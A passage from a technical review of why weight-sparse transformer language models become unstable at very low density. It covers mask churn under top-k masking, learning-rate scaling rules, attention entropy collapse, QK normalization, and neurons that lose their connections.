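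Updating more inactive weights also helped in language models. A Transformer-XL model at density 0.2 reached a perplexity of 19.8 on Wikipedia articles (WikiText-103) when every weight received updates, compared with 21.3 when only the largest 40% did. The dense model reached 18.3.

### When a zeroed weight can return in the OpenAI models

As described earlier, an inactive weight in the OpenAI procedure starts every step at zero and has to get past the cutoff in a single step. Gao and colleagues contrast this with Top-KAST, which keeps the old values. Let τ be the cutoff, the smallest magnitude that survives masking at a given step. Apart from neurons that the code protects from losing too many weights, an inactive weight enters the mask only if

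α · |m̂| / (√v̂ + ε) > τ

This condition and the numbers that follow are inferences from the procedure, not measurements.

Suppose a matrix with 5,000 entries at density 0.001 has five active weights, with values 0.200, 0.080, 0.030, 0.014 and 0.010. For simplicity, these stay fixed. Three inactive weights have updates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 times the learning rate, and the other updates are negligible.

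| Learning rate α | The three updates | Cutoff after the step | Active weights replaced | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.009, 0.006, 0.003 | 0.010 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.018, 0.012, 0.006 | 0.014 | 1 of 5 | 0.0004 |
| 0.04 | 0.036, 0.024, 0.012 | 0.024 | 2 of 5 | 0.0008 |
| 0.16 | 0.144, 0.096, 0.048 | 0.048 | 3 of 5 | 0.0012 |

A higher learning rate brings in more new weights, but each replacement raises the cutoff, which makes the next one harder. Churn therefore depends on the ratio τ/α rather than on the learning rate alone.

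The mask can't change once this ratio is above a certain limit. With OpenAI's β₁ of 0.9 and β₂ of 0.95, an Adam step can't exceed about 1.17α after the effect of bias correction becomes negligible. If the smallest active weight is larger than that, no inactive weight can replace it, however useful the new connection would be.

Noise may also set a lower limit on the cutoff. If gradients are purely random and ε is negligible, a rough calculation suggests that about one update in a thousand exceeds 0.7α. A matrix that keeps one weight in a thousand then can't have a cutoff much below 0.7α, because too many entries would exceed it. Near this limit, many weights would enter the mask by chance. OpenAI's ε of 0.1 could lower the limit by making typical updates much smaller, depending on the size of the gradients.

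The mask should become harder to enter as the learning rate decays. Suppose the learning rate peaks halfway through training, when the cutoff is 0.7α, and the cutoff's absolute value then stays fixed. When the learning rate falls to 60% of its peak, the cutoff is about 1.17α and no inactive weight can enter. With a linear decay to zero, this happens 70% of the way through training. In practice, gradients and weight decay can shrink the weakest active weights and lower the cutoff, so the mask may keep changing for longer.

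Gao and colleagues believe their method could explore different masks more efficiently. They don't say why, but the entry condition is a plausible reason. The models may even have too much churn and too little at the same time, because weights near the cutoff move in and out of the mask by chance while useful connections with small gradients never enter it.

However, resetting weights to zero probably makes each replacement less disruptive. A new weight enters at no more than about 1.17α, and the weight it replaces is even smaller. In 2:4 training, both weights can be any size. The jumps in the *S-STE* experiments may therefore overstate the harm from one replacement in an OpenAI model, though even a small weight may matter when each neuron has only about two connections.

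### Approximate selection

How the code selects the top k entries also affects which weights can enter the mask. In the early OpenAI experiments where approximate selection made optimization worse, the selection buckets lined up with the rows of the matrix. Selecting within rows gives each row its own cutoff, so a weight of 0.3 could be dropped from a row with several larger weights while another row keeps one of 0.01. Replacements would also concentrate in the rows with the lowest cutoffs. Gao and colleagues report neither loss nor churn figures for these runs.

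Selecting less often also saves time. Hu and colleagues usually update their 2:4 masks every 40 steps, and Jayakumar and colleagues got comparable results selecting weights every 100 steps instead of every step. Gao and colleagues suggest spreading the selection over many steps as a possible way to make their own training more efficient. This could greatly change the entry condition. If inactive weights kept their updates for 40 steps before the next selection, one with a steady gradient could reach about 40α instead of α. It would enter more easily, but the model's output could jump much more when it did.

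### Does churn cause instability or accompany high learning rates?

A higher learning rate makes every update larger, including those that change the mask. If a sparse run has both high churn and loss spikes, the learning rate could be causing both. Hu and colleagues used the same learning rate in every run of their translation experiment, which is evidence that it did not cause both the churn and the differences in final quality at density 0.5. Neither they nor Gao and colleagues tested whether the learning rate explains spikes near a density of 0.001.

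A toy problem from *S-STE* shows how the two can interact. The loss is (w₁ − w₂)², and the model can use only the larger weight. If STE training starts from weights of (0.2, 0.1) with a learning rate of 0.25, each step swaps the two values, so the loss never falls. A dense model reaches zero loss in one step.

We can repeat this problem with OpenAI's rule, which resets the inactive weight to zero, but use plain gradient descent instead of Adam. The weights start at (0.2, 0), where the loss is 0.04.

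| Learning rate | Does the mask change? | Loss after one step | Loss after one step with a fixed mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | no | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |
| 0.3 | yes | 0.0144 | 0.0064 |
| 0.6 | yes | 0.0576 | 0.0016 |

The same pattern repeats at every later step. At a learning rate of 0.3, the mask changes every time, yet the loss keeps falling, though more slowly than with a fixed mask. At 0.6, the loss grows without limit. Churn is equally high in both cases, so it can't predict divergence by itself. The learning rate isn't the whole explanation either, because a model with a fixed mask would still train well at 0.6.

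An experiment on a real model should therefore vary the two separately. Starting from one checkpoint at density 0.001, with annealing finished, researchers could continue training in four ways:

| | Normal churn | Altered churn |
|---|---|---|
| High learning rate | ordinary training | limit the number of replacements per step |
| Low learning rate | ordinary training | force as many replacements as at the high rate |

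If limiting replacements removed the spikes at the high learning rate, this would show that the spikes require mask changes. If the spikes continued, the size of the updates to the active weights would be a more likely cause. Forcing replacements at the low learning rate would test whether churn alone can cause spikes, although forced replacements swap larger weights for smaller ones and may do more harm than natural ones. Comparing the old and new masks, as *S-STE* does, would show how much of any spike appears when the mask changes.

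The runs should also continue long enough to compare final losses, because limiting replacements might smooth the loss curve but produce a worse model, as happened in ResNet-50 when Jayakumar and colleagues stopped exploration too early.

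## Fixed masks at extreme sparsity: keeping signals and updates at the right scale

Experiments with fixed random masks suggest that low density by itself mainly weakens the signals inside the network and slows learning. Higher learning rates can compensate, but they may bring back the risk of instability. The language-model experiments only go down to a density of about 0.008, so conclusions about 0.001 are extrapolations.

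### How low density weakens signals

Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the layer has n inputs and density d, a random mask leaves the unit with about dn of them. Suppose that the initial weights are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², and that the inputs have a mean square of q. The variance of the unit's output is then

Var(y) = d · n · σ² · q

With unchanged initialization, the output variance is therefore d times its dense value, and the typical output size is scaled by √d. For example, a dense layer with 2,048 inputs, q = 1 and σ² = 1/2,048 has an output variance of 1. At a density of d = 0.001, the variance is 0.001 and a typical output is about 0.03.

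Gradients shrink in the same way during backpropagation, because each input feeds only a fraction d of the units it would feed in a dense layer.

Normalization only partly fixes this. A GPT-2-style transformer normalizes each block's input but adds the block's raw output to the residual stream. An MLP block multiplies by two weight matrices in a row, and each scales the signal by √d, so at density d = 0.001 the output is roughly a thousandth of its dense size. Dense embeddings keep their full size and are much larger than what the blocks add, so at the start of training the model would predict almost entirely from the current token.

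### When a unit has about two inputs

The variance formula gives the average output variance over many units. In a dense layer, nearly every unit is close to that average, but at a density of 0.001 few are. The table shows calculated values for a random mask over 2,048 inputs with Gaussian initial weights. The last column gives the standard deviation of the output variance across units, as a percentage of its mean.

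| Density | Average inputs per unit | Units with no inputs | Spread of output variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | none | 3% |
| 0.1 | 205 | practically none | 12% |
| 0.008 | 16 | fewer than 1 in a million | 43% |
| 0.001 | 2 | 13% | 121% |

At density 0.001, about 13% of the units have no inputs, 26% have one, and 6% have five or more. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant restores the average variance, but it leaves these differences in place and has no effect on the units with no inputs.

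One refinement is to set each unit's initial weights according to the number of connections it actually has. *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (Evci, Ioannou and colleagues, 2020) found that gradients flow poorly through newly initialized sparse networks and proposed this kind of correction. It removes the differences caused by unequal numbers of inputs, but with only two random weights, the output variance would still have a spread of 100%, because both weights may happen to be small or large. OpenAI's minimum of four nonzero weights per neuron or attention channel avoids the most extreme cases.

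Small networks can train even when each unit has few inputs. *Random Sparse Lifts* (2025) trained handwritten-digit classifiers whose first-layer units each had about 10 of 784 possible inputs, a density of 0.013. With 128 units in that layer, accuracy was only 3% lower than in the dense network. Transformer language models are much deeper and have a harder task, so this is weak evidence about them.

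### Sparse maximal update parameterization

The most complete treatment of the scale problem comes from Cerebras Systems, a maker of AI chips. Dey, Bergsma and Hestness (2024), in *Sparse maximal update parameterization*, extended an existing method called maximal update parameterization, or µP. With µP, researchers can tune the initialization and learning rate on a narrow model and reuse them in a wide one. The sparse version, SµPar, does the same for changes in density. It requires that the typical size of three quantities in each layer stay the same at any width or density:

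- the layer's outputs
- the gradients that the layer passes back to its inputs
- the change in the layer's outputs caused by one weight update

The variance formula implies that the variance of the initial weights must grow in proportion to 1/d to keep the outputs the same size as the density d falls. The same correction keeps the gradients at the right size if the layer has equal numbers of inputs and outputs.

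The learning rate also has to grow by a factor of 1/d, whereas the typical size of an initial weight grows only by 1/√d. Initial weights are unrelated to the inputs, so their contributions to the output partly cancel, and the sum grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Weight updates depend on the inputs, so their contributions tend to push the output in the same direction, and the sum grows in proportion to the number of inputs. For example, 100 contributions of size 1 add up to about 10 if their signs are random and to 100 if their signs agree. Adam's steps are largely independent of gradient size, so this argument still holds for smaller gradients as long as they stay well above ε.

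Let σ₀² and α₀ be the initial variance and learning rate tuned on a dense model of width n₀. The rules for a model of width n and density d are

σ² = σ₀² / (d · n/n₀)  and  α = α₀ / (d · n/n₀)

They apply only to the sparse weight matrices in the attention and MLP blocks. Embeddings, biases and normalization layers stay dense and keep their µP settings. To find σ₀ and α₀, Dey and colleagues tried 350 random combinations of settings in a dense model of width 256 with 39 million parameters.

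The learning-rate rule relies on the law of large numbers, so it strictly holds only as the number of inputs per unit goes to infinity. The researchers warn that training may behave differently when each neuron has few nonzero weights. At a density of 0.001, the warning applies to nearly every neuron in a model of width 2,048.

### Results under standard settings

Dey and colleagues confirmed that signals shrink by measuring activations during the first ten training steps of a two-layer model of width 2,048. With standard settings or plain µP, the attention and MLP activations shrank towards zero as density fell, but with SµPar they hardly changed.

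In two-layer models of width 4,096 trained on 306 million tokens, the best learning rate also changed with sparsity. It rose somewhat unpredictably under standard settings and jumped more abruptly under plain µP. Under SµPar, the best value of α₀ stayed near 0.016 at every sparsity. Correcting only the initialization or only the learning rate did not keep the best settings constant.

The largest experiment used a model with a width of 2,048 and 610 million parameters before sparsification, trained on about 12 billion tokens. At 99.2% sparsity (a density of 1/128), the loss with SµPar was 11.9% lower than with standard settings and 1.9% lower than with plain µP.

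The 11.9% figure is too high an estimate of the density correction's effect, because the learning rates differed so much. The standard model used 0.0002 at every density. According to the published settings, at the lowest density the sparse layers had a learning rate of about 0.002 under µP and 0.26 under SµPar. Even in the dense model, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 48% with the µP settings, compared with 46% with standard settings. Comparing SµPar with µP therefore isolates the density correction better.

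Tuning the learning rate separately for each method also narrows the gap. In the two-layer models, SµPar's loss was then only 0.8% lower than with standard settings on average, and 2.1% lower than with µP. Dey and colleagues attribute most of the gap in the large models to poorly tuned learning rates.

### Three learning-rate rules

SMET and the OpenAI procedure also raise the learning rate as density falls, but by much less. The table gives each rule's learning rate relative to that of a dense model with the same width.

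| Rule | Factor | Density 0.1 | Density 0.008 | Density 0.001 | Initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SµPar | 1/d | 10 | 125 | 1,000 | enlarged by 1/√d |
| SMET | 1/√d | 3.2 | 11 | 32 | no density correction described |
| OpenAI | 1/√L0 | 3.2 | 11 | 32 | the model starts dense |

At density 0.001, SµPar's learning rate is 32 times that of the other rules, but its initial weights are also 32 times as large. SµPar and SMET therefore increase the step size relative to the initial weights by the same factor. With SMET's factor and unchanged initialization, the outputs and the changes to them are both √d times as large as in a dense model, so each step changes the output by the same proportion. SµPar also restores the absolute sizes, so the blocks' outputs are no longer tiny compared with the embeddings.

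Xiao and colleagues justify SMET's factor by citing µP and the smaller number of active inputs. They also wanted to compensate for the small steps that regrown weights take during warmup. But they don't derive the square root, and applying µP to Adam gives 1/d.

Noise may be another reason for the square root. Part of every update reflects the random choice of batch rather than a useful direction, and the effects of this part on the output partly cancel. A factor of 1/√d keeps the random part of the output change the same size as in a dense model, while 1/d makes it 32 times as large at density 0.001. The useful part dominates when a unit has thousands of inputs, but with two inputs the random part may be just as large. The case for 1/d is therefore weakest at the densities of OpenAI's sparsest models.

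Moving masks need a smaller correction because they tend to keep large weights. If the weights are Gaussian, the largest 0.1% account for about 1.3% of the sum of squares. Magnitude masking would then reduce the output variance about 80-fold, compared with 1,000-fold for a random mask. Dey and colleagues saw SµPar overcorrect when they combined it with RigL or gradual magnitude pruning. With SµPar, the best learning rate fell as sparsity increased, whereas it still rose under standard settings. Large surviving weights may also help explain why the dense learning rate worked well in *The Journey Matters*, which gradually pruned models that started dense.

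The optimizer also affects the comparison. With OpenAI's large ε, weaker backward signals could require a further increase in the learning rate. Adafactor scales its steps by the root-mean-square of the weights. At density 0.001, including the zeros makes this value 32 times smaller if the nonzero weights keep their size. Dey and colleagues cite work by Frantar and colleagues that corrected the resulting small steps by leaving the zeros out of the calculation.

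Because the OpenAI rule depends on L0 rather than density, it also differs from SMET's when width changes. If width doubles and L0 stays the same, density falls to a quarter and each unit keeps half as many inputs. The OpenAI factor doesn't change, while SµPar doubles the learning rate. The difference may matter little in practice because Gao and colleagues searched for the best learning rate in every experiment.

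*When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), another paper by the SMET researchers, reports results that favour 1/d. They trained LLaMA-2-type models with the same kind of random regrowth as SMET, at constant densities as low as 0.0625. In a sweep at densities of 0.25 and 0.125, multiplying the dense learning rate by 1/d worked best. At these densities, 1/d is only 2 to 2.8 times SMET's factor, so the result doesn't establish that a 1,000-fold increase would work at a density of 0.001. The result also seems to conflict with the overcorrection that Dey and colleagues observed, but they changed the initialization as well and used RigL's gradient-based regrowth.

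Fine-tuning experiments suggest that updating fewer weights can by itself raise the best learning rate. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train random subsets of the weights in small pretrained Qwen2.5 models. Smaller subsets needed higher learning rates to match the results of training every weight. Weak forward signals can't explain this, because the untrained weights keep their pretrained values. When fewer weights move, each one has to move further to change the output by the same amount.

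### Weak signals, slow learning and spikes

Weak signals probably don't cause spikes directly, because if a layer's outputs and the changes to them both shrink, each update disturbs the model less. In the published results with fixed masks, models with uncorrected settings ended with higher losses and did better at higher learning rates, which fits this explanation. But Dey and colleagues report only final losses, not loss curves, so their results can't rule out brief spikes.

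Signals or updates that are too large are more dangerous. When Dey and colleagues varied the size of the initial weights, they compared losses early in training because models with widely varying initialization tended to become unstable later. Their learning-rate plots for RigL and gradual pruning also leave out runs that diverged. But a model whose mask changes during training could diverge for other reasons, including the cold start of regrown weights.

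Weak signals could still lead to spikes indirectly. A researcher who sees slow learning may raise the learning rate of the whole model, although only the sparse layers need it. The dense embeddings and output layer then take larger steps too, and Chen and colleagues found that a high learning rate can make dense models unstable. SµPar avoids this by raising the rate only in the sparse layers. In OpenAI's models, the embeddings are sparse as well, so SµPar's division between sparse and dense layers doesn't apply directly.

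Even when only the sparse layers have a higher learning rate, the steps may become too large for individual weights. With SµPar's published settings and a width of 2,048, a full Adam step at the peak learning rate is about 7% of a typical initial weight in the dense model, 75% at a density of 1/128, and 209% at 0.001. At 0.001, each unit has about two inputs, so one such step could reverse the sign of a weight that supplies half the unit's signal. Training worked at 1/128, where each unit had about 16 inputs, but that is weak evidence that it would work at 0.001.

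A direct test would be to train models with a fixed random mask at density 0.001, keep the dense layers at their usual learning rate, and vary only the sparse layers' learning rate, from 32 to 1,000 times the dense value. Spikes only near the upper end of that range would point to oversized updates, while spikes throughout it would suggest that having so few inputs per unit is itself a problem.

Very sparse models also seem to benefit more from decaying the learning rate all the way to zero. *Straight to Zero* (2025) used SµPar in 610-million-parameter models and compared decay to zero with decay to 10% of the peak rate. The advantage of decaying to zero grew with sparsity, reaching 1.64% of the loss at a density of 0.0625. The paper attributes this to the larger number of training tokens per nonzero weight. Noise from large updates could also contribute, but a lower final loss doesn't show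 that the runs with the higher final rate had spikes.

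## Attention logit growth and entropy collapse: does the dense-model diagnosis carry over?

Sparse models tend to need higher learning rates. In dense models, a high learning rate can make the attention logits, the scores that determine which tokens a head attends to, grow until nearly all of the head's attention falls on one token. Training may then oscillate or diverge. Interventions on dense models (density 1) show that this growth can cause a run to collapse. We found no measurements of attention logits or entropy during weight-sparse training, so it is unclear whether the same thing happens at a density of 0.001.

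### How concentrated attention is

For each token, an attention head computes a query q and compares it with the keys of the tokens it can attend to. If queries and keys have d_h entries each, the logit for key j is

z_j = q · k_j / √d_h

The softmax turns the logits into attention weights, p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_i), which add up to 1. Attention entropy measures how evenly the head spreads them:

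H = − Σ p_j ln p_j

The attention entropy H over T keys is ln T if every key gets the same weight and 0 if one key gets all the weight. Entropy collapse means that H falls to nearly zero. The table shows values calculated for 256 keys, the context length of most of OpenAI's weight-sparse models, when one logit is higher than the other 255, which are all equal.

| Lead of the highest logit | Attention on its key | Entropy (nats) | Change in attention per unit of logit |
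|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 5.55 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 37% | 4.16 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 92% | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 98.9% | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 20 | over 99.999% | 0.00001 | 0.0000005 |

Doubling the lead from 5 to 10 removes nearly all the entropy. The last column, p(1 − p), shows why a head may have trouble recovering. At a lead of 20, small changes in the logit barely affect the head's attention, so the gradient through the softmax is tiny.

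A drop in entropy can also be a normal part of learning. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), entropy fell rapidly during the first few hundred steps, then partly recovered and stabilized. The paper's model attends to selected tokens but does not have sparse weights.

### Logit growth in dense models

Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, found that low attention entropy and unstable training occurred together in models for images, speech and translation. To test for a causal link, they multiplied all the attention logits of an image classifier by ten during training. Doing this at epoch 10 of 100, while the learning rate was still warming up, drove entropy in the first block to nearly zero and made training unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, though it ended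 up less accurate than an undisturbed one. Dividing the logits by 100 at epoch 10 hurt performance but did not destabilize training, so a sudden change of scale was not enough by itself to cause the instability.

"Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse" proves a lower bound on attention entropy. If each row of logits has norm at most σ, the bound for 256 keys is 4.15 nats at σ = 5, 0.12 at σ = 10 and 0.00001 at σ = 20. Because this is only a lower bound, large weights make collapse possible but don't force it.

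The proposed remedy, spectral reparameterization, replaces each weight matrix W with γW/σ(W), where σ(W) is the largest singular value of W, the most W can stretch a vector. The learned number γ then sets the maximum stretch. Adam can change γ by only about the learning rate per step, whereas without the reparameterization, thousands of weights moving together can change the maximum much faster. Of eight training configurations tested for an image classifier, seven diverged with the original method, but all eight converged with spectral reparameterization.

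In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced logit growth in small language models by raising the learning rate. Larger models diverged at lower learning rates. QK normalization, which rescales queries and keys to a standard size before their dot product, let a 1.2-billion-parameter model train at a learning rate of 0.3. The logits grew because the queries and keys became longer (doubling both lengths quadruples the logits), not because they pointed in more similar directions.

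Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence rather than brief spikes, and they already used gradient clipping in their runs. They also found that models trained with maximal update parameterization still needed QK normalization at high learning rates. The sparse version of this parameterization may therefore also fail to prevent logit growth, even though it keeps signals at the right scale.

### Interrupting a collapse

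The best causal evidence for language models comes from Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One QK Channel, Many Sources*. They used a known fault in which low-precision arithmetic inside attention made all six runs of GPT-2-type models collapse within 1,400 steps. They computed each gradient with and without the fault, then gave the clean version to only one part of the model. None of eight runs collapsed when the query and key weights received clean gradients, but seven of eight collapsed when the MLP weights did.

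Faults outside attention had the same effect. Rounding the gradients of MLP or value weights to four bits made the query weights grow and all four runs collapse, but none of four runs with QK normalization in each head collapsed.

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues removed the part of each update that lay along the three strongest directions of the query and key matrices. The query matrix's largest singular value stayed below 16, and no run collapsed within 15,900 steps. When they instead removed an equal amount from other directions, that value rose above 230 and two of four runs collapsed. Because the updates were equally large in both cases, this shows that growth in particular directions drove the failure.

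Finally, they let the logits grow and switched on QK normalization only when a measure of the largest logits passed 30. All six runs of the basic GPT-2 model remained stable, while both unprotected runs ended with losses of about 10. Cutting the learning rate tenfold at the same point did not prevent divergence, and every run that collapsed had used gradient clipping. Logit growth could therefore still destabilize a sparse run that uses clipping.

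These results show that attention can transmit a failure that begins elsewhere, but the researchers induced the failures with low-precision arithmetic. Other failures may not involve attention. For example, Chen and colleagues linked fast spikes in dense models to normalization and output logits.

Errors that kept the same sign from step to step caused collapse, while errors of the same size with random signs did not. By analogy, random swaps near the cutoff of a changing mask might affect attention less than a disturbance in the same direction at every step. Xie and colleagues trained no sparse models, so this is a hypothesis.

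### QK-Clip and the limits of QK normalization

QK-Clip limits logits by changing the weights. According to *Knocking-Heads Attention* (2025), the developers of Moonshot AI's large language model Kimi K2 identified logit spikes in certain heads as the main cause of loss spikes and introduced QK-Clip to prevent them. After an optimizer update, the training code measures the largest logit S in each head. If S exceeds a threshold τ, the code shrinks that head's query and key weights enough to reduce the logit to τ. For S = 2,500 and τ = 1,000, the code could multiply both sets of weights by √0.4, or about 0.63.

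Newer results conflict on whether QK normalization or QK-Clip controls logits better. In *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), a 400-million-parameter model had lower logits and fewer large gradient spikes with QK normalization than with QK-Clip. In *DriveZero* (2026), which describes a self-driving model, the largest query–key product was 5,125 with QK normalization and 995 with QK-Clip. QK-Clip also prevented the loss spikes that occurred without it.

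The disagreement probably arises because many versions of QK normalization multiply the normalized queries and keys by learned gains, which can grow. In *QK-Normed MLA*, this growth levelled off. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), which presents a model for tabular data, removed the gains after attention scales kept growing despite QK normalization.

It also matters whether each head is normalized separately. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which normalizing all the heads of a layer together let a few heads dominate and their logits grow. Normalizing each head separately stopped this. The difference could be large in OpenAI's models, where a width of 2,048 would give 128 heads of 16 dimensions. With joint normalization and no gain, one head could in principle account for the layer's entire norm and reach a logit of 512, compared with 4 under separate normalization.

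### What sparse models tell us so far

Gao and colleagues' description of the OpenAI architecture and training doesn't mention QK normalization or report attention logits or entropy. Their finding that training needed gradient clipping is compatible with entropy collapse, which Zhai and colleagues associate with large gradients. But many other problems produce large gradients too.

The closest measurements we found come from pruning an already trained model. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30% to 70% of GPT-2's attention heads or MLP neurons without further training. Average attention entropy rose from 2.01 nats in the original model to about 3.5 when they removed 70% of the heads. It rose because a head whose query and key weights are all zero gives every key the same logit and therefore attends uniformly.

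Removing neurons instead of heads had mixed effects on attention entropy. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka chose the neurons at random, entropy fell to 1.64 at 30% removal and 1.48 at 70%, but was 2.05 at 50%. Removing neurons by magnitude raised entropy slightly. So the effect of missing weights depends on where they are, and zeros in the MLP blocks can sharpen attention even when the attention weights are unchanged. These results are weak evidence about training, where the remaining weights could adapt or grow.

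The better-supported explanation for the spikes that Xiao and colleagues observed at density 0.25 is that regrown weights took oversized first steps. Xiao and colleagues removed the spikes without changing the attention mechanism. Some of the damage may still have passed through attention, because oversized steps in the query and key matrices change the logits. Repeating the experiment while keeping Adam's moments only for regrown query and key weights would test this. If the spikes disappeared, attention would be an important part of the mechanism.

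### Reasons to expect smaller or larger logits

OpenAI's activation rule, which zeroes all but the largest quarter of the activations, may keep many logits small. It applies to queries, keys and values separately. Gao and colleagues don't say whether it selects within each head or across all heads. If it selects within heads, each query and key has four nonzero entries out of 16, so at most four terms contribute to their dot product. If the positions of these entries were random, a query and a key would have one position in common on average. They would have none in common 27% of the time, and the logit would then be exactly zero.

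However, having fewer terms in the dot product does not limit the size of each term. A logit of 10 in a 16-dimensional head requires a dot product of 40. Entries of about 1.6 are enough if all 16 channels contribute equally, but if the query and key share only one channel, both entries must be about 6.3. Such concentration occurs in the OpenAI models, where the circuit that closes strings depends on a single query–key channel.

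The surviving weights may not have to be very large to produce such entries. Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights lead to more extreme residual-stream activations. At width 2,048, a normalized activation vector has a length of about 45. If nearly all of that length were in one channel, a weight of 0.14 on that channel would be enough to produce a query entry of 6.3, whereas a channel with an activation of 1 would require a weight of 6.3.

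Higher learning rates could speed up this growth, but having fewer weights per channel partly offsets the effect. Suppose every input has a size of about 1 and every weight takes a full Adam step. At learning rate α, a dense query channel with 2,048 inputs then changes by 2,048α if all the contributions have the same sign and by about 45α if the signs are random. A sparse channel with four weights, OpenAI's usual minimum, and a learning rate 32 times as high changes by 128α in the first case, which is much less than the dense channel, and by 64α in the second, which is slightly more.

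Queries and keys can also reinforce each other's growth. *QUEST* (2026) describes how a key vector that helps reduce the loss becomes longer, which can make related query vectors longer too. In a sparse head, this feedback might involve only a few weights, which masking is unlikely to remove because they are already large. Weight decay would slow their growth.

Keeping only the largest activations in each query and key does not by itself prevent training, at least in models with dense weights. *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (2026) trained GPT-2 and Qwen3 models from scratch with 8 or 16 active features in each query and key. Language-modelling quality stayed fairly close to that of ordinary attention, although the models did relatively poorly on retrieval tasks.

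### Attention sinks and small heads

Some of the OpenAI models have attention sinks, which let a head attend to nothing in particular. Each head learns a number s that adds an extra term to the softmax denominator:

p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(s) + Σ exp(z_i))

Gao and colleagues found that sinks made attention circuits cleaner without much effect on the loss. They did not measure whether sinks made training more stable.

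Learned sinks could reduce the need for large logits. In an ordinary softmax, the weights on real tokens must add up to 1, even when a head has nothing useful to contribute. Dense models often develop their own sinks to absorb this unneeded attention. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces these to a few tokens with extreme activations, which normalization turns into nearly constant vectors. A learned sink avoids the need for such tokens.

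However, sinks make entropy harder to interpret. If all 256 logits are zero and s is 8.5, the sink takes 95% of the attention. The entropy is then only 0.47 nats, counting the sink as an extra key, even though the head is inactive and its logits haven't grown. Measurements on these models should include the largest logit and the sink's share as well as entropy.

Sharp attention can also be useful, as in OpenAI's bracket-counting circuit, which predicts whether a flat or a nested list should close. One head measures nesting depth by averaging over the context with nearly uniform attention. A later head puts this depth in a query channel and compares it with a strong sink. On a flat list, most of the attention goes to the sink, while on a nested list the other logits exceed the sink's and the head produces an output. If training reduced all the logits to keep entropy high, the head would distinguish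 the two cases less reliably.

Gao and colleagues chose 16-dimensional heads partly for interpretability, because they had the impression that small heads were more likely to have a single meaning. A collapse in one of 128 heads might do less damage than a collapse in one of a few large heads, but they published no test of this.

### QK normalization with 16 dimensions

In 16-dimensional heads, QK normalization without a learned gain would limit attention quite strongly. Dividing a query or key by its root-mean-square gives it a length of √16 = 4. The dot product of a query and a key is therefore between −16 and 16, and dividing it by √16 gives a logit between −4 and 4.

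A head attends most sharply if one key has a logit of 4 and the other 255 have −4. The first key's share of attention is then

e⁴ / (e⁴ + 255 e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.92

This requires all the other keys to point directly away from the query. If their logits are 0 instead, the share is only about 18%. With GPT-2's usual 64-dimensional heads, the logits can reach ±8 and the maximum share exceeds 99.99%. The logit range also depends on the implementation. The formula in *IMU-1* (2026) omits the division by √d_h and includes a learned gain that starts at 1, so in a 16-dimensional head its logits could initially range from −16 to 16.

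An 18% share of attention might be enough for the string-closing circuit. Its value channel carries the type of quotation mark, so if the other tokens contribute little to that channel, weaker attention shrinks the signal without changing its sign. Larger weights later in the model could make up for the smaller signal.

The bracket-counting circuit would have a more basic problem, because it represents nesting depth by the size of a query entry. If this entry is 1 for a flat list and 2 for a nested one, and the other query entries are zero, normalization turns both values into 4, and the head can no longer distinguish the lists.

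A model trained with QK normalization might learn a different solution. If a bias subtracted 1.5 from the query entry, the values would be −0.5 and 0.5, which normalization would turn into −4 and 4. With a suitable sink, attention to the tokens would then switch from about 2% to 98%. So the limit doesn't rule out sharp thresholds, but it could change how circuits implement them. An entry close to zero could also flip sign easily.

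### Side effects on the mask

Methods for controlling logits could also change which weights survive top-k magnitude masking. QK-Clip shrinks the weights of one head, but the OpenAI procedure ranks all the weights in a matrix together. If clipping multiplies a head's weights by 0.63, a weight 1.4 times as large as the cutoff falls below it, and the next masking step may remove it. Clipping could therefore disconnect part of the head. Spectral reparameterization avoids this problem when it scales the whole matrix equally, because the ranking stays the same.

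QK normalization makes the overall scale of a head's weights irrelevant to attention but leaves the weights themselves unchanged. Two heads could compute the same logits with weights of very different sizes. Masking would still favour the head with larger weights and might remove connections from the other for no useful reason.

Another option is a separate learning rate for the query and key weights. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) sets learning rates for individual parameters to limit how quickly logits change. In the OpenAI procedure, lower rates would also make it harder for inactive query and key weights to enter the mask.

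A soft cap limits the attention logits directly and does not initially change the weights or their ranking, so it would be a good way to test the dense-model diagnosis at a density of 0.001. Researchers could restart a run from a checkpoint shortly before a spike and train on the same data with and without the cap. If the cap prevented the spike and the logits had been rising beforehand, attention would probably be part of the cause. If the spike still occurred with the cap, large logits would not be necessary for it.

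## Neurons and learned gates that switch off for good

Part of a sparse network can permanently stop learning while the loss curve stays smooth. Under top-k masking, this can happen to neurons that lose their connections. If the model instead learns which weights to keep, every weight can switch off. Gao and colleagues saw both failures but published no count of dead neurons, so we don't know how much capacity their sparsest models lost.

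### How masking disconnects a neuron

An MLP neuron reads the input x through its incoming weights w_in and adds to the block's output through its outgoing weights w_out. Its activation is h = GELU(w_in · x + b), where b is a bias and GELU is a smooth function that equals zero at zero. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the block's output, then

gradient of w_out = h · g

gradient of w_in = (w_out · g) · GELU′(w_in · x + b) · x

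The gradient on each side therefore depends on the weights on the other side. The table shows what happens when masking removes all of a neuron's weights on one or both sides and its bias is zero.

| Missing weights | Gradient of incoming weights | Gradient of outgoing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing only | zero | nonzero whenever the neuron activates |
| Incoming only | nonzero | zero |
| Both | zero | zero |

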